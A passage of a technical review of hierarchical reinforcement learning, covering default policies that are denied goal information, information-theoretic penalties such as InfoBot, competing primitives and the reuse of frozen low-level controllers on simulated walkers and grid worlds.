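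For a new body, the designer has to hide information about the body from the high-level controller. A high-level controller that depends on the angles of eight joints cannot direct a walker with twelve, so it receives only the target's location or a camera image. Tirumala and colleagues kept this controller and its default fixed while a new low-level controller learned to carry out the commands. The command penalty still varied with the agent's situation, so it gave the new low-level controller a learning signal at every step. In a grid world, they mapped the penalty around each square and found that it guided the agent towards the goal.

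### Fixed and learned defaults for commands

The simplest high-level default is N(0, 1) at every step. It does not depend on the past, so the penalty is the same for repeating a command as for switching to its negative.

An autoregressive default predicts the next command from the previous one. In the version that Tirumala and colleagues used, it has the form

zₜ ~ N( φzₜ₋₁, 1 − φ² ),

where the second entry is the variance. This choice of variance keeps the overall distribution of commands at N(0, 1). They tried φ = 0.9 and φ = 0.95. With φ = 0.95 and a previous command of 1, the default has mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.31. Sending another command with mean 1 and the same standard deviation costs about 0.01 nats, while reversing to a mean of −1 costs 19.5 nats. Under the fixed N(0, 1) default, either command would cost 1.21 nats.

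The autoregressive default suits commands that change slowly, such as a heading, but it puts a very large penalty on a sudden turn. It also does less to discourage sending coordinates, because once the high-level controller has sent the target's location, repeating it adds little penalty while the target stays put.

A learned autoregressive default replaces the fixed rule with a network that outputs the mean and variance of each command from the previous one. Other learned defaults also take the shared information as input, with or without a memory of earlier steps. A learned default can move towards the commands that the agent often sends in a given situation, which lowers the penalty on them. With a fixed default, only the agent and its low-level controller can adapt, by assigning common movements to commands that are already probable.

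### Holding a command for several steps

The high-level controller can issue a new command at every step or hold each one for a fixed number of steps. In the 2019 objective, a held command incurs its penalty only when the high-level controller issues it. Holding the 0.82-nat command for eight steps adds 0.82 nats to the penalty before discounting, whereas drawing a new command from the same distribution at each step would add 6.5 nats under a fixed default. If the low-level controllers are separate, any divergence between their actions still adds to the penalty at every step.

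A command held for several steps links the actions taken during them, so the two-level bound has to apply to whole trajectories. Tirumala and colleagues proved the bound without discounting for trajectories of any length, then rewrote the discounted penalty as a weighted sum of the undiscounted penalties up to each step. All the weights are positive, so the bound also holds for the discounted penalty.

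In the grid world, each command lasted for as many moves as the body needed to advance one square, which for some bodies was up to eight consecutive moves in the same direction. Holding a command works well when the right choice cannot change before the command ends, but a moving target can change it.

### Shared or separate low-level controllers

Sharing the low-level controller leaves fewer parameters to train. It also makes reuse easy, since the designer can freeze the controller on a new task and train only a new high-level controller to send it commands. But the agent can then perform only movements that some command already produces. If the new task requires a jump and the old ones required only walking, a better high-level controller may not be enough.

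When the agent and the default policy have separate low-level controllers, any departure of the agent's controller from the default's adds to the penalty on actions. On a new task, the old low-level controller stays fixed as the default while the agent's controller learns, either from scratch or from a copy of the old weights. The agent's controller can learn to jump, for example, if the extra reward exceeds the penalty. In the 2020 experiment with a gap to jump, starting from the copy brought no large gain over starting from scratch.

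Separation also allows the two low-level controllers to have different inputs. If only the agent's controller received the goal, its actions could carry goal information that the command did not. The penalty on actions would then cover that additional information, so that controller could still use the goal but would be penalized for doing so.

### One training step

In both papers, the continuous-control agents learned from stored experience. By default, the 2020 agents trained on batches of 512 ten-step sequences. The updates follow the actor–critic procedure for a single-level policy, modified to handle the command.

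The algorithm first draws new commands for the stored situations from the current high-level controller, instead of reusing the commands that the agent sent during data collection. This is possible because a command affects the environment only through the action, which is already in the data. The algorithm then computes the penalties on commands and, if the low-level controllers are separate, on actions.

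The critic now receives the command as well as the situation and the action, because a held command affects later actions, and an autoregressive default makes later penalties depend on the command too. Some stored actions came from older versions of the policy, so the algorithm gives less weight to actions that the current policy is less likely to take. The current step's penalty enters the policy's update directly rather than through the critic's target, because the action at that step cannot change it.

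To update the policy, the algorithm writes the command as a function of the high-level controller's inputs and random noise, so the two levels form one continuous calculation from observations to action. If the critic's estimate rises as the action moves to the right, the update changes the low-level controller's weights to move the action that way. It also changes the high-level controller's weights so that the command produces more of that movement.

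The critic's estimate also depends directly on the command, which provides a second way to adjust the high-level controller. Tirumala and colleagues did not use this method in 2019 because it tended to make learning unstable. In 2020, they reported worse performance when they trained the high-level controller through the command alone.

Finally, the default policy learns by distillation. Its high level imitates the agent's distribution over commands, and its low level, if separate, imitates the agent's distribution over actions given the command. Distillation is unnecessary with a shared low-level controller and a fixed Gaussian default, because the policy update already trains the only low-level controller. When the default is learned, the agent's penalty again uses a delayed copy of it, which the 2020 agents normally refreshed every 100 updates.

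### Instability with learned defaults

Tirumala and colleagues reported in 2020 that training with learned high-level defaults was sometimes unstable and that they had to set the initial weights carefully. The appendix they cited for details lists network sizes and learning rates but no initialisation method, so others cannot easily repeat their precautions.

They did not identify a cause. One possibility is that a learned default leaves the scale of the commands undetermined. A command from N(10, 5²) against a default of N(0, 10²) incurs the same penalty, 0.82 nats, as N(1, 0.5²) against N(0, 1). The two high-level modules could therefore change scale together without changing the penalty, forcing the low-level controller to keep adapting to commands of a different size. A fixed N(0, 1) default would prevent this drift.

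Other researchers have trained the default before reinforcement learning begins. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2021) learned a default over skills from recorded data and found it essential for transferring those skills to new tasks. *Leveraging Demonstrations with Latent Space Priors* learns both the default for commands and the low-level controller from demonstrations, and trains only a new high-level controller on each transfer task. Learned high-level defaults can therefore work well, at least when they do not have to follow an agent that is still changing.

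Learning the default in advance also has risks. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021) found that common types of default learned from demonstrations could make later training slow and unstable. Non-parametric defaults, whose complexity can grow with the amount of data, fixed the problem. This finding concerns defaults learned from expert demonstrations, so it does not explain the instability that Tirumala and colleagues encountered when the default and the agent learned together.

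## Experiments that vary what the default policy sees

In theory, a default policy that can't see the goal helps when different goals call for similar movements, whereas one that sees it can simply copy the agent's policy. Galashov and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training agents on the same tasks with different inputs to the default policy. Tirumala and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2020 and looked more closely at what each default policy had learned.

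### Three bodies and three sets of inputs

The 2019 experiments used three simulated bodies: a jumping ball with three actuators, the four-legged walker with eight, and a humanoid with 21. In the sparse-reward tasks, the body had to reach targets, push a box to a target, or collect apples in a maze using a camera image. In the dense-reward tasks, it earned reward at every step for keeping close to a set speed while walking in a given direction or running along a corridor without hitting walls.

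Galashov and colleagues gave the default policy one of three sets of inputs. The smallest contained only proprioception. An intermediate set added part of the task information, such as the position of the box, and the full set contained everything the agent's policy received. The baseline agent had no learned default and used entropy regularization instead. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

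On sparse-reward tasks with the walker or the humanoid, restricting the default policy's inputs sped up learning considerably. Defaults that received only proprioception gave the largest gains on most of these tasks. Adding other inputs helped in only a few cases, mainly when the agent had to push a box and the default received the box's position.

The benefit was especially clear when the walker had to reach a specific target and the number of targets varied from one to three. The baseline's performance fell sharply as targets were added, while the agent with a proprioceptive default still solved the task reliably. The researchers suggested that the default quickly learns to walk, which keeps the agent moving across the floor until it finds the right target.

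The jumping ball learned at about the same speed with or without a default policy. It has only three action dimensions, so its movements may have too little structure for a default policy to capture.

Dense rewards also removed most of the benefit. With a reward for being close to the moving target, the default gave the walker no advantage. The humanoid benefited at first but then learned more slowly than the baseline. It typically learns to stand before it moves towards targets, and the penalty may have held it back at that second stage. Gradually reducing the default's influence during training worked better than either the baseline or a constant penalty.

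The tuned penalty weights may partly explain the similar results on dense-reward tasks. Galashov and colleagues used α = 0.0001 on the walking task, compared with 0.006 for the walker's moving-target task and 0.1 for the humanoid's. The walking task gives a reward of up to 1 per step, so a divergence of one nat incurs a penalty of one ten-thousandth of that maximum. With such a small weight, the default policy can have little effect on behaviour.

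### How much of the gain comes from hiding

To separate the effect of hiding information from the effect of discouraging rapid policy changes, Galashov and colleagues replaced the default with an older version of the agent's own policy, updated every 100 steps. On the walker's moving-target task, this agent learned faster than the baseline. The agent with a proprioceptive default learned faster still, and only that further gain can be due to the restricted default.

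Other changes to the method mattered less on this task. The gain remained when the KL divergence was reversed, and when the penalty affected only the current policy update and not the estimates of future reward. Learning was slower and noisier with one simulated walker collecting data instead of 32 in parallel, but the default policy still helped.

Comparing default policies that see different inputs is the most informative part of the design, because the task and the agent's own inputs stay the same. The comparison with the baseline is less even, because the researchers tuned the baseline for each task and then tuned the default policy's settings on top of the best baseline configuration, giving agents with a default policy an extra round of tuning. They also reported a single penalty weight per task, which may have suited some sets of inputs better than others.

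The researchers measured learning speed by the number of stored transitions the learning algorithm had processed. The algorithm can use the same transition several times, so a gain on this measure doesn't translate directly into less experience in the simulator. They published learning curves but no overall estimate of the speed-up.

### Where the agent departs from its default

Galashov and colleagues plotted the divergence along one path of the trained walker. As the theory predicts, it was low between targets and rose sharply near each one, where the walker has to stop and turn towards the next.

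Tirumala and colleagues found the same pattern for the humanoid in 2020. The divergence spiked whenever a new target appeared and fell once the humanoid settled into its new direction. When the default policy controlled the humanoid on its own, it mostly moved the humanoid forward, with an occasional sharp turn.

These spikes measure goal information only approximately. A Gaussian default policy predicts turns poorly when the agent may turn either way, so part of each spike probably comes from the default's Gaussian shape.

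### Reusing a trained default

Galashov and colleagues also reused trained default policies as the reference for the penalty on a new task. In this task, the walker had to push a box to one of two targets and then go to the other.

One experiment compared three pretrained default policies. The first was trained on the moving-target task and received only proprioception. The second also received only proprioception but was trained on a task with a box and a single target. The third was trained on the same box task and received the box's position as well as proprioception. All three made learning significantly faster. The second helped more than the first, and the third helped most.

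The walker earned 10 for delivering the box, 10 for reaching its own target and another 50 for doing both. Agents often got stuck at a total reward of 10 per episode because they had learned only to walk to their own target. The default policy that saw the box's position helped the agent avoid this.

This result favours hiding the target, but not the box, from the default policy, since pushing depends on where the box is. Reuse was also relatively easy in this experiment because the old and new tasks had the same body and the same kind of box.

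### A default with no inputs

Galashov and colleagues ran a different kind of test on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks in a simulated 3D world, including navigation, laser tag and finding objects from written instructions. At each step the agent chooses a combination of movements, such as going forward while turning right. Earlier agents had used a small set of combinations chosen by hand, but this agent had to choose from 648.

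The baseline's default was uniform over all 648 actions. The researchers compared it with three learned defaults:

- a network that received the current image and the previous action but had no memory;
- a network with memory that received only the agent's past actions;
- a single list of 648 probabilities, the same in every situation.

All three defaults outperformed the baseline. The default based on past actions was slightly worse than the other two, and the fixed list did surprisingly well even though it used no observations. During training it became much less uniform, moving forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, and turning right more often than left.

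This bias helps the agent explore. Ignoring turns, an agent that follows these probabilities for 100 steps ends up 60 steps ahead of its starting point on average. If it were equally likely to go forward, go backward or do neither, it would typically end up only about 8 steps from the start. The researchers thought the preference for right turns was useful too, because an agent that always turns the same way at junctions follows the wall and avoids going in circles.

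The gain disappeared with the original hand-designed actions, which already favoured forward movement. The learned default had therefore mostly recovered knowledge that a person had built into those actions. This is useful when nobody knows which actions to favour, but it is weak evidence that hiding information from the default helps. Every learned default lacked some of the information available to the agent's policy, so the experiment compared learned defaults with a uniform one and did not test restricted defaults against unrestricted ones.

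### What each default does on its own

In 2020, Tirumala and colleagues returned to the task in which a four-legged walker pushes a box to one target and then walks to another. The rewards were the same as before, and most agents again tended to walk to their own target without getting the box to its target. Default policies with partial information worked better than one with full information, and the agent learned fastest when its default received proprioception and the box's position.

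To find out what the default policies had learned, the researchers let three of them control the walker without the agent's policy. The default that received only proprioception made the walker wander without a clear direction. The one that also received the box's position made it go to the box and push it around. The one that received proprioception and the target locations made it walk towards the targets.

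These behaviours suggest why the inputs affected learning speed. A walker that wanders will sometimes bump into the box, and one that regularly pushes it is much more likely to deliver it to a target by chance. A default that walks to targets could instead reinforce the partial solution in which many agents were already stuck. Tirumala and colleagues pointed out that the best default depends on the task. If touching the box carried a negative reward, for example, the default that walks to targets might be better, though they did not test this.

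In three further tasks, the walker had to push a box to one of three targets, the walker had to reach one of three targets, and the humanoid had to follow a moving target. Every default policy improved on the baseline, even with full information, but partial information gave better results. Proprioception alone tended to work best when the task involved only locomotion.

The 2020 results repeat the main findings of 2019, but they are not an independent replication. Nine of the ten researchers on the earlier study also worked on the later one, and the bodies, tasks and learning algorithm were similar. Selection may also have inflated the gains over the baseline, because each learning curve shows the best configuration found. For the humanoid, the researchers tried four penalty weights and three learning rates for the default. If they tested every combination, agents with a default had 12 times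 as many chances to produce a good curve as the baseline. Selection would not explain why partial information beat full information, since both kinds of agent had a default to tune.

### Hiding the past

A default policy without memory has no access to the past, in addition to having no access to the goal. Tirumala and colleagues studied the effect of this in a sequential navigation task, where the agent moves between four targets and the next target depends on the last two it visited.

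With the targets numbered 0 to 3, if the agent has visited target 1 and then target 0, the next is target 2 with probability 90% and target 3 otherwise. If it came to target 0 from target 2, the next is target 3 with probability 90%. Averaged over where the agent came from, the other three targets are equally likely. A default policy that can use only the current target therefore has 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next one. Using the previous target as well reduces this to 0.47 bits.

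In the easy version of the task, the agent's policy received the identity of the next target. The default policy received the locations of all four targets and the body's position and velocity, but not which target came next. The default was either a network without memory or an LSTM, which carries information from step to step. With a simple point-like body, both types made learning faster than having no default.

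The researchers then reused the defaults on a harder version of the task, in which the agent had to visit four targets in a fixed order. It received a reward of 10 for each correct target and 50 for completing the sequence. Both defaults sped up learning considerably, and the one with memory helped significantly more. The new policy also started with a copy of the default's weights, so the gain may come partly from these initial weights and partly from the penalty.

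They also let the pretrained defaults control the body on the hard version without further training. The returns below are averages over 100 episodes for each of five seeds. Some are for two-level defaults, with or without memory in the upper level.

| Default policy | Memory | Return when run alone | KL divergence from the training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level | No | 33.94 | 0.762 |
| Two-level | No | 43.82 | 0.760 |
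| Single-level | Yes | 82.00 | 0.191 |
| Two-level | Yes | 81.28 | 0.262 |

The maximum return is 90, so the defaults with memory nearly solved the task before any new learning. Defaults without memory moved from target to target but visited each about equally often. If the divergences are in nats, choosing randomly among the other three targets would give 0.77, almost exactly the value for these defaults. The defaults without memory did worse even though the researchers gave them an extra input about the agent's progress through the sequence.

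The hard version favoured memory because its fixed order was a likely one given the ordering used in training. A default with memory assigns low probability to orders that were rare in training, so it could slow learning on a task that requires one. The value of memory also depends on whether the past helps predict what comes next. Galashov and colleagues noticed no difference when they gave their default an LSTM in the continuous-control experiments. In their moving-target task, each new target appeared at a random location, so earlier targets gave no information about the next one.

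Using two levels brought no consistent advantage. It improved transfer with the point-like body, possibly because keeping the low-level controller fixed left fewer parameters to train. With the four-legged walker, defaults with memory again led to faster learning in both versions. Among the defaults without memory, the two-level one did better than the single-level one during the original training but worse on transfer. Tirumala and colleagues could not explain why the two-level defaults failed to help there.

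### Tests outside DeepMind

In a related experiment, Bagatella, Christen and Hilliges (2022, *SFP*) trained default policies on 4,000 recorded trajectories of a simulated robot arm reaching for random points. They then used the defaults to guide exploration on other tasks, such as opening a window. The agent drew each action either from its own policy or from the default, and a learned weight determined how often it used each. They kept the default fixed during this stage and used no KL penalty.

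Some defaults received the current state, which included the goal. Others received only the last one, two, five or ten actions, so they lacked even proprioception. On the original reaching task, every default helped, and those with the state made learning slightly faster than the others did. On the other tasks, defaults with the state could stop helping, while those based on past actions continued to help. Bagatella and colleagues attributed this to covariate shift, since the new tasks produced states that the default had not been trained on.

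Another experiment added a constant error to the agent's observations. A default policy based on the state gave near-optimal behaviour when there was no error but became much less useful as the error grew. The default policy based on past actions was weaker without the error, but its performance generally held up as the error increased.

The ETH results support DeepMind's finding that fewer inputs can make a default policy more useful on new tasks, but they do not establish that proprioception is the right input to keep. The gains also came from a different method than DeepMind's. When Bagatella and colleagues instead combined an action-based default with a KL penalty, the agent performed worse. They argued that a policy that responds only to the current state cannot properly match a default that depends on past actions. This objection does not apply to the sequential-navigation experiments,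 where the agents had memory.

A default based on past actions and trained only on reaching had not learned any grasping movements, so picking up and placing an object remained difficult. When the new task was close to the recorded one, defaults with access to the state still worked better than those based on past actions.

A designer can also prevent the default from copying the agent's policy without hiding any information from it. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), the two are identical recurrent networks with the same perceptual inputs, but training compresses the default, which pushes it towards simpler behaviour than the agent's. The default still differs usefully from the agent's policy in the paper's simulations, but these concern human and animal decision-making, so they do not show whether compression would work as well as a mask for a walker.

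## Charging for goal information in place of hiding it

A designer who masks an input decides before training that a module will never need it. The designer can instead let the policy see the goal and subtract a penalty from the reward for each bit of goal information in its actions. The agent then benefits from using the goal only where doing so raises the reward by more than the penalty. A KL penalty towards a goal-free default policy has a similar effect, because the KL divergence is never less than the goal information in the action. In small grid worlds, a computer can calculate how many bits of goal information each step requires.

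### How many bits a step requires

Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, considered an agent that moves north, south, east or west through rooms joined by doorways. Any empty cell can be the goal, and all are equally likely. Every step has a reward of −1 except the step onto the goal, which has 0. Identifying the goal takes 9.4 bits, which corresponds to about 680 cells.

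Many shortest routes usually lead to the same goal, so the agent can choose among them without losing reward. Van Dijk looked among the best-performing policies for the one whose actions depend least on the goal. He measured this dependence by I(A;G|S), the conditional mutual information between the action A and the goal G given the agent's position S. The minimum averaged 1.06 bits per step, and with four possible moves, no step can require more than 2 bits.

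This policy makes the same move for as many goals as it can, so the agent keeps to a network of preferred routes through the doorways. Van Dijk called this ritualised behaviour. It resembles the general skill that designers hope to get by hiding the goal, although here the policy receives the goal at every step.

The average of 1.06 bits per step counts some information more than once, because an agent heading for the same doorway needs the same fact at each step. At that rate, a route of 12 steps would use 12.7 bits, more than it takes to identify the goal. Van Dijk therefore also calculated new goal information, the part of each action's dependence on the goal that earlier positions and actions have not revealed. If the starting cell is unrelated to the goal, new goal information adds up to at most 9.4 bits over a whole route.

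*What do You Want to do Today?* (Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) introduced the basic measure with a grid of six rooms and calculated how much reward the agent loses when it uses less goal information. With half the goal information the best policy needed, the agent still achieved close to 90% of the maximum expected reward.

### Why goal information peaks at subgoals

In the six-room world, the agent needed the most goal information in central cells, particularly where the lines between different doorways cross. If a crossing has four exits and the goal is equally likely to lie beyond any of them, the agent needs 2 bits to choose the right move. In a doorway only two moves are useful, so it needs at most 1 bit. If the goal lies ahead on nine visits out of ten, it needs 0.47 bits.

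The penalty helps create these peaks. An agent that limits its use of goal information keeps to moves that suit many goals and puts off choosing between them. Van Dijk and colleagues compared this to least-commitment planning, in which a planner delays decisions until it has to make them. A crossing is often the last cell where the agent can delay without taking a longer route. They also noted that such an agent conceals its goal, since an observer learns little from its moves until it reaches a crossing.

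New goal information is distributed somewhat differently. Van Dijk weighted each cell by how often the agent visits it and found peaks at the crossings and around the doorways. Before entering a room, the agent only needs to know that the goal is beyond the door. Once inside, it needs the goal's position within the room and can discard the earlier fact. At the crossings, the agent needs additional information but has little to discard.

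These changes in what the agent needs to know suggest natural places to divide a task. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011), by van Dijk and Polani, treats the states that require new goal information as subgoals and uses them to build options automatically. These subgoals come from the agent's family of goals, whereas many other methods find subgoals from the layout of the world alone.

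### Information limits in a two-level policy

A designer can also penalize other kinds of information. In *Hierarchical Behaviours* (2009), van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv kept the goal fixed and measured how much information the agent needed about its own position. The best policy without a hierarchy used 1.27 bits per step. They then added a high-level controller that chose one of two options at each step, and a low-level controller that received the option and the agent's position.

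The total information the two levels use about the state is I(S;O) + I(S;A|O), where S is the state, O is the option and A is the action. This total is never lower than that of a flat policy with the same action probabilities. When the search minimised only this total, the option carried no information, so the hierarchy served no purpose.

The levels divided the work only after the researchers also penalised the larger of the two levels' information use. The high-level controller then used 0.83 bits and the low-level controller 0.98 bits. The larger figure was 23% below that of the undivided policy, but the total rose to 1.81 bits. Preliminary results in a smaller, two-room world were better when each option lasted two steps, averaging 0.97 bits per step against 1.03 for an undivided policy. Penalising information use therefore doesn't automatically make a hierarchy worthwhile. In these examples,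 the benefit came from limiting how much information each level used or from using one choice for several steps.

### InfoBot's encoder and its bound

Exact calculation becomes impractical when there are many goals or the policy is a neural network. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) replaces the exact calculation with a bound that standard reinforcement learning can optimise. Its objective is the expected reward minus β I(A;G|S), where β sets how strongly the objective penalises the use of goal information, as α does in the KL-regularized objective.

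InfoBot's policy has two parts. An encoder receives the state and the goal and outputs a distribution over a vector z. A decoder receives the state and a sample of z, and outputs action probabilities. As with the command in a two-level agent, the penalty on z is an upper bound on the goal information in the action:

I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S) ≤ E[ KL( p(z|s,g) ‖ N(0,1) ) ].

Training subtracts β times the last quantity from the reward, which maximises a lower bound on the original objective.

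InfoBot's design is almost the same as that of the two-level agent with a shared low-level controller and a fixed Gaussian default. The encoder acts as the high-level controller, z is its command, and the decoder acts as a low-level controller that never receives the goal. Penalizing goal information therefore still relies on masking the goal from the decoder. The main difference is that InfoBot's decoder receives the whole state except the goal, whereas the low-level controller in DeepMind's walker received only proprioception and the command.

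InfoBot also has an implicit default policy, the average of its goal-specific policies. Goyal and colleagues use the term "decision states" for states where the agent departs from this average. Their example is a T-shaped maze in which the agent starts at the foot and the goal is at either end of the top bar. Every cell on the way is a bottleneck by some common definitions, but the right move depends on the goal only at the junction. If both goals are equally likely, the agent needs one bit of goal information at the junction and none elsewhere.

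This count is correct only if the average weights each goal by its probability given the agent's position. In the left arm, the goal is almost certainly on the left, but the paper's formula uses the overall goal probabilities. Its default policy would therefore turn back half the time, and the penalty would be one bit in every cell of the arm. The fixed Gaussian used in training avoids this, because the encoder can output N(0, 1) in the arm and the decoder can still continue along it. The paper's update rule adds the penalty to the reward, although its objective subtracts it.

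### Decision states as an exploration bonus

After training, Goyal and colleagues froze the encoder, discarded the decoder and trained a new policy on harder mazes. The new policy's reward was

r = rₑ + ( β / √c(s) ) KL( p(z|s,g) ‖ N(0,1) ),

where rₑ is the reward from the environment and c(s) counts visits to the state. The divergence now adds to the reward instead of reducing it. A state with a divergence of 0.82 nats gives a bonus of 0.82β when the count is 1 and 0.082β when it reaches 100. The decline keeps the agent from returning to the same junction only to collect the bonus.

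The bonus is useful because decision states tend to lie where routes to different goals separate, so an agent that seeks them can explore more routes. Galashov and colleagues found high divergence in similar places, near the walker's targets. But when they reused a default policy on a new task, the penalty pulled the agent towards familiar behaviour, whereas InfoBot's bonus rewards an agent for reaching places where familiar behaviour is not enough.

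An agent can find such states without goals supplied by a designer. Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach many different states reliably and chose as subgoals the states where the policy needed the most information about its current option. They reported that these subgoals led to better exploration and faster learning in difficult grid worlds than subgoals that earlier methods had learned from supplied goals.

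### Transfer to larger mazes

Goyal and colleagues first tested whether the trained policy itself worked in larger environments. In one task, the agent must cross a chain of rooms to reach a goal in the last one, but it sees only a small area around itself. After training on two rooms, InfoBot reached the goal almost every time in mazes of ten small rooms. An ordinary actor–critic agent (A2C) that received the goal solved fewer than half of them. InfoBot had learned to follow walls, which works in a maze of any length.

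Another task had nine rooms arranged in a grid, with an object in one of the outer rooms. The agents trained on rooms of 3 by 3 squares and were tested on larger ones. A third task used a maze with dead ends, and the agents trained on a 6 by 6 version and were tested on an 11 by 11 version. The table gives success rates for these two tests of the policy and for the exploration bonus in the chain of rooms.

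| Test | InfoBot | InfoBot with β = 0 | Actor–critic baseline | Curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find object, 5 by 5 rooms | 81% | 44% | 56% | Not reported |
| Find object, 8 by 8 rooms | 61% | 24% | 36% | Not reported |
| 11 by 11 maze | 64% | Not reported | 5% | 47% |
| Exploration bonus, 3 rooms | 90% | Not reported | 0% | 95% |
| Exploration bonus, 5 rooms | 85% | Not reported | 0% | 54% |

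Setting β = 0 gives the most informative comparison because it removes the penalty but keeps the network. Without the penalty, this network did worse than ordinary A2C. Adding the penalty raised success by 37 percentage points at both room sizes, so the encoder and decoder alone do not explain the gain.

The exploration results depended more on the size of the maze. With three rooms, InfoBot did slightly worse than both the curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for situations it predicts poorly, and a bonus based only on visit counts. With five rooms, the count-based bonus failed completely and the curiosity bonus did much worse than InfoBot. InfoBot had the advantage of an encoder trained on similar two-room mazes, while the other bonuses used no earlier tasks.

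For each grid world, Goyal and colleagues tried five values of β between 0.005 and 0.9 and reported the one that gave the largest improvement, but they describe no similar search for the baselines. This uneven tuning may have inflated the reported gains, though it is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 85% versus 0%.

InfoBot also learned faster than a standard method on simulated walking and hopping tasks, and faster than the same network with β = 0. These tasks had no separate goal, so the researchers used states with high estimated value as goals. The results suggest that the bottleneck can help with continuous control, but the experiments didn't test whether a movement skill learned for one set of targets transfers to another.

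### Primitives that compete to act

InfoBot penalizes a policy only for using information about the goal, but a designer can extend the penalty to everything the policy observes. Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* for a set of low-level policies called primitives, and removed the high-level controller. They argued that a high-level controller has to make good choices in every state, so it can fail in a new environment even when the low-level skills still work.

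Each primitive has its own encoder and decoder. The decoder receives only z, so even information about the body's posture has to pass through the penalised encoder. For primitive k, the amount of state information is

Lₖ = KL( p(zₖ|s) ‖ N(0,1) ).

Each primitive's weight is then proportional to exp(Lₖ). The agent can follow the primitive with the largest weight, sample one according to the weights, or mix their actions. Each primitive receives a share of the reward equal to its weight, minus a penalty proportional to Lₖ.

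Suppose one primitive uses 2 nats and another uses 1, giving them weights of 73% and 27%. If they split a reward of 1 by weight and the charge is 0.1 per nat, the first nets 0.53 and the second 0.17. If the first cut its use to 1 nat, its share would fall to half and its net reward to 0.40. In a state with no reward to share, both would do better by using less information. Each primitive therefore has an incentive to use information only in states where it can obtain reward.

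A further penalty on the weighted average of the Lₖ discourages one primitive from dominating. It equals log Σ exp(Lₖ) minus the entropy of the weights, so it favours more even weights and a low value for the largest Lₖ. The designer then has two penalty coefficients to tune.

In the main test with a simulated body, a four-legged robot first learned to walk in an environment without walls. The researchers made four copies of the trained policy and fine-tuned them as primitives in a maze with several possible goals.

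| Method | Success with 3 goals | Success with 10 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided policy | 11% | 4% |
| Option-critic | 18% | 7% |
| Meta-learning shared hierarchies | 32% | 5% |
| Explicit high-level policy | 21% | 11% |
| Competing primitives | 68% | 40% |

Option-critic jointly learns options and how to choose between them, while meta-learning shared hierarchies trains a new high-level controller for each task to choose among low-level policies shared across tasks. With three goals, the competing primitives succeeded more than twice as often as the best alternative, and with ten goals, more than three times as often.

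The maze results do not show how much the information penalty contributed to the primitives' success. Replacing an explicit high-level policy with competing primitives changes both how the agent selects a skill and what training penalises, and the comparison does not test either change alone. The primitives also kept learning in the maze, so their success does not show that a low-level controller can transfer unchanged.

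A grid-world experiment came closer to testing direct reuse. After training the primitives to unlock a door and then pick up an object in the next room, Goyal and colleagues tested them on each step alone, without further training. The same primitives became active in both new tasks. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the primitives had divided the original task into reusable parts.

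### Charging for the complexity of the default

The minimum description length principle, from statistics, selects the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* describes minimum description length control, in which the agent's policy takes the place of the data and the default policy takes the place of the model. Training favours high reward, a small divergence between the policy and the default, and a simple default. The default may receive the goal, but using it can make the default more complex.

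At the junction with two equally likely goals, an agent that turns correctly 90% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.53 bits per turn if the default ignores the goal. A default that uses the goal could remove this penalty. If the additional rule took 100 bits to describe, it would be worth adding under the description-length principle only if the agent made more than about 190 turns.

Compression can remove details that a designer did not think to mask, but it does not guarantee that the default policy will contain no goal information. If a few goals recur often enough, storing the routes to them may save more information than it takes up. The results from the paper's agents support the general idea that a compressed default policy can improve generalization.

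### Comparing a price with a mask

The methods divide the choices differently between the designer and training.

| Method | Designer chooses | Training determines | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy without the goal | The default's inputs | Where the agent departs from the default | Mask and penalty weight |
| InfoBot | Which input counts as the goal | Where actions depend on that input | Penalty weight |
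| Competing primitives | The number of primitives | What information each primitive uses | Two penalty weights and the number of primitives |
| Compressed default | How to measure complexity | Which inputs the default uses | Weights on divergence and complexity |

Penalising the use of an input is safer than masking it when the designer doesn't know which inputs matter, because the policy can still use the input when it brings enough reward. But a badly chosen penalty can be as damaging as a badly chosen mask. A penalty that is too high can make the agent give up on rare goals, while one that is too low lets the policy specialise to each goal.

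Penalising an input and masking it also have different effects when the input changes on a new task. A penalty encourages a network to rely less on the input during training, but the network still receives it, and unfamiliar values may disrupt the network's behaviour. A masked input cannot cause this kind of covariate shift. InfoBot offers this protection only for the goal, because its decoder depends on the rest of the state.

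The experiments described here do not compare penalizing the use of goal information with hiding the goal on the same tasks. Goyal and colleagues compared InfoBot with the same network without a penalty, but not with a separately trained default that lacked the goal. The DeepMind experiments varied the default's inputs while keeping a KL penalty in place. A direct comparison would give both methods the same body, tasks and tuning budget. It would also need to vary the low-level controller's other inputs separately, because these differ between InfoBot and the DeepMind walkers even though both withhold the goal.

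## Reusing a frozen low-level controller on new tasks

A direct way to test whether a low-level controller has learned a reusable skill is to train it on one task, freeze its weights, and let a new high-level controller send it commands on another task. The frozen controller cannot adapt, so what it learned has to be useful unchanged. Heess and colleagues ran this test in 2016 on three simulated bodies. Their low-level controllers never received the goal, but the agents also differed from their baselines in several other ways, so it is hard to say how much hiding the goal contributed.

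### Training, discarding and freezing

In these agents, the low-level controller acted at every step, and the high-level controller issued a new command, a vector of ten numbers, every ten steps. The high-level controller received all observations and had a memory. The low-level controller had no memory and received only proprioception and the command.

During pre-training, the low-level controller and a provisional high-level controller jointly learned an easy task with dense rewards. The high-level controller passed on goal information that the low-level controller lacked, so the low-level controller had to learn to respond to commands. The researchers then discarded the high-level controller.

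For each new task, they froze the low-level controller and trained a new high-level controller from random initial weights. The new controller could have different inputs and a larger network, since only the ten-number command connected it to the low-level controller. It also sampled its commands from a learned distribution, whereas the provisional controller's commands were deterministic.

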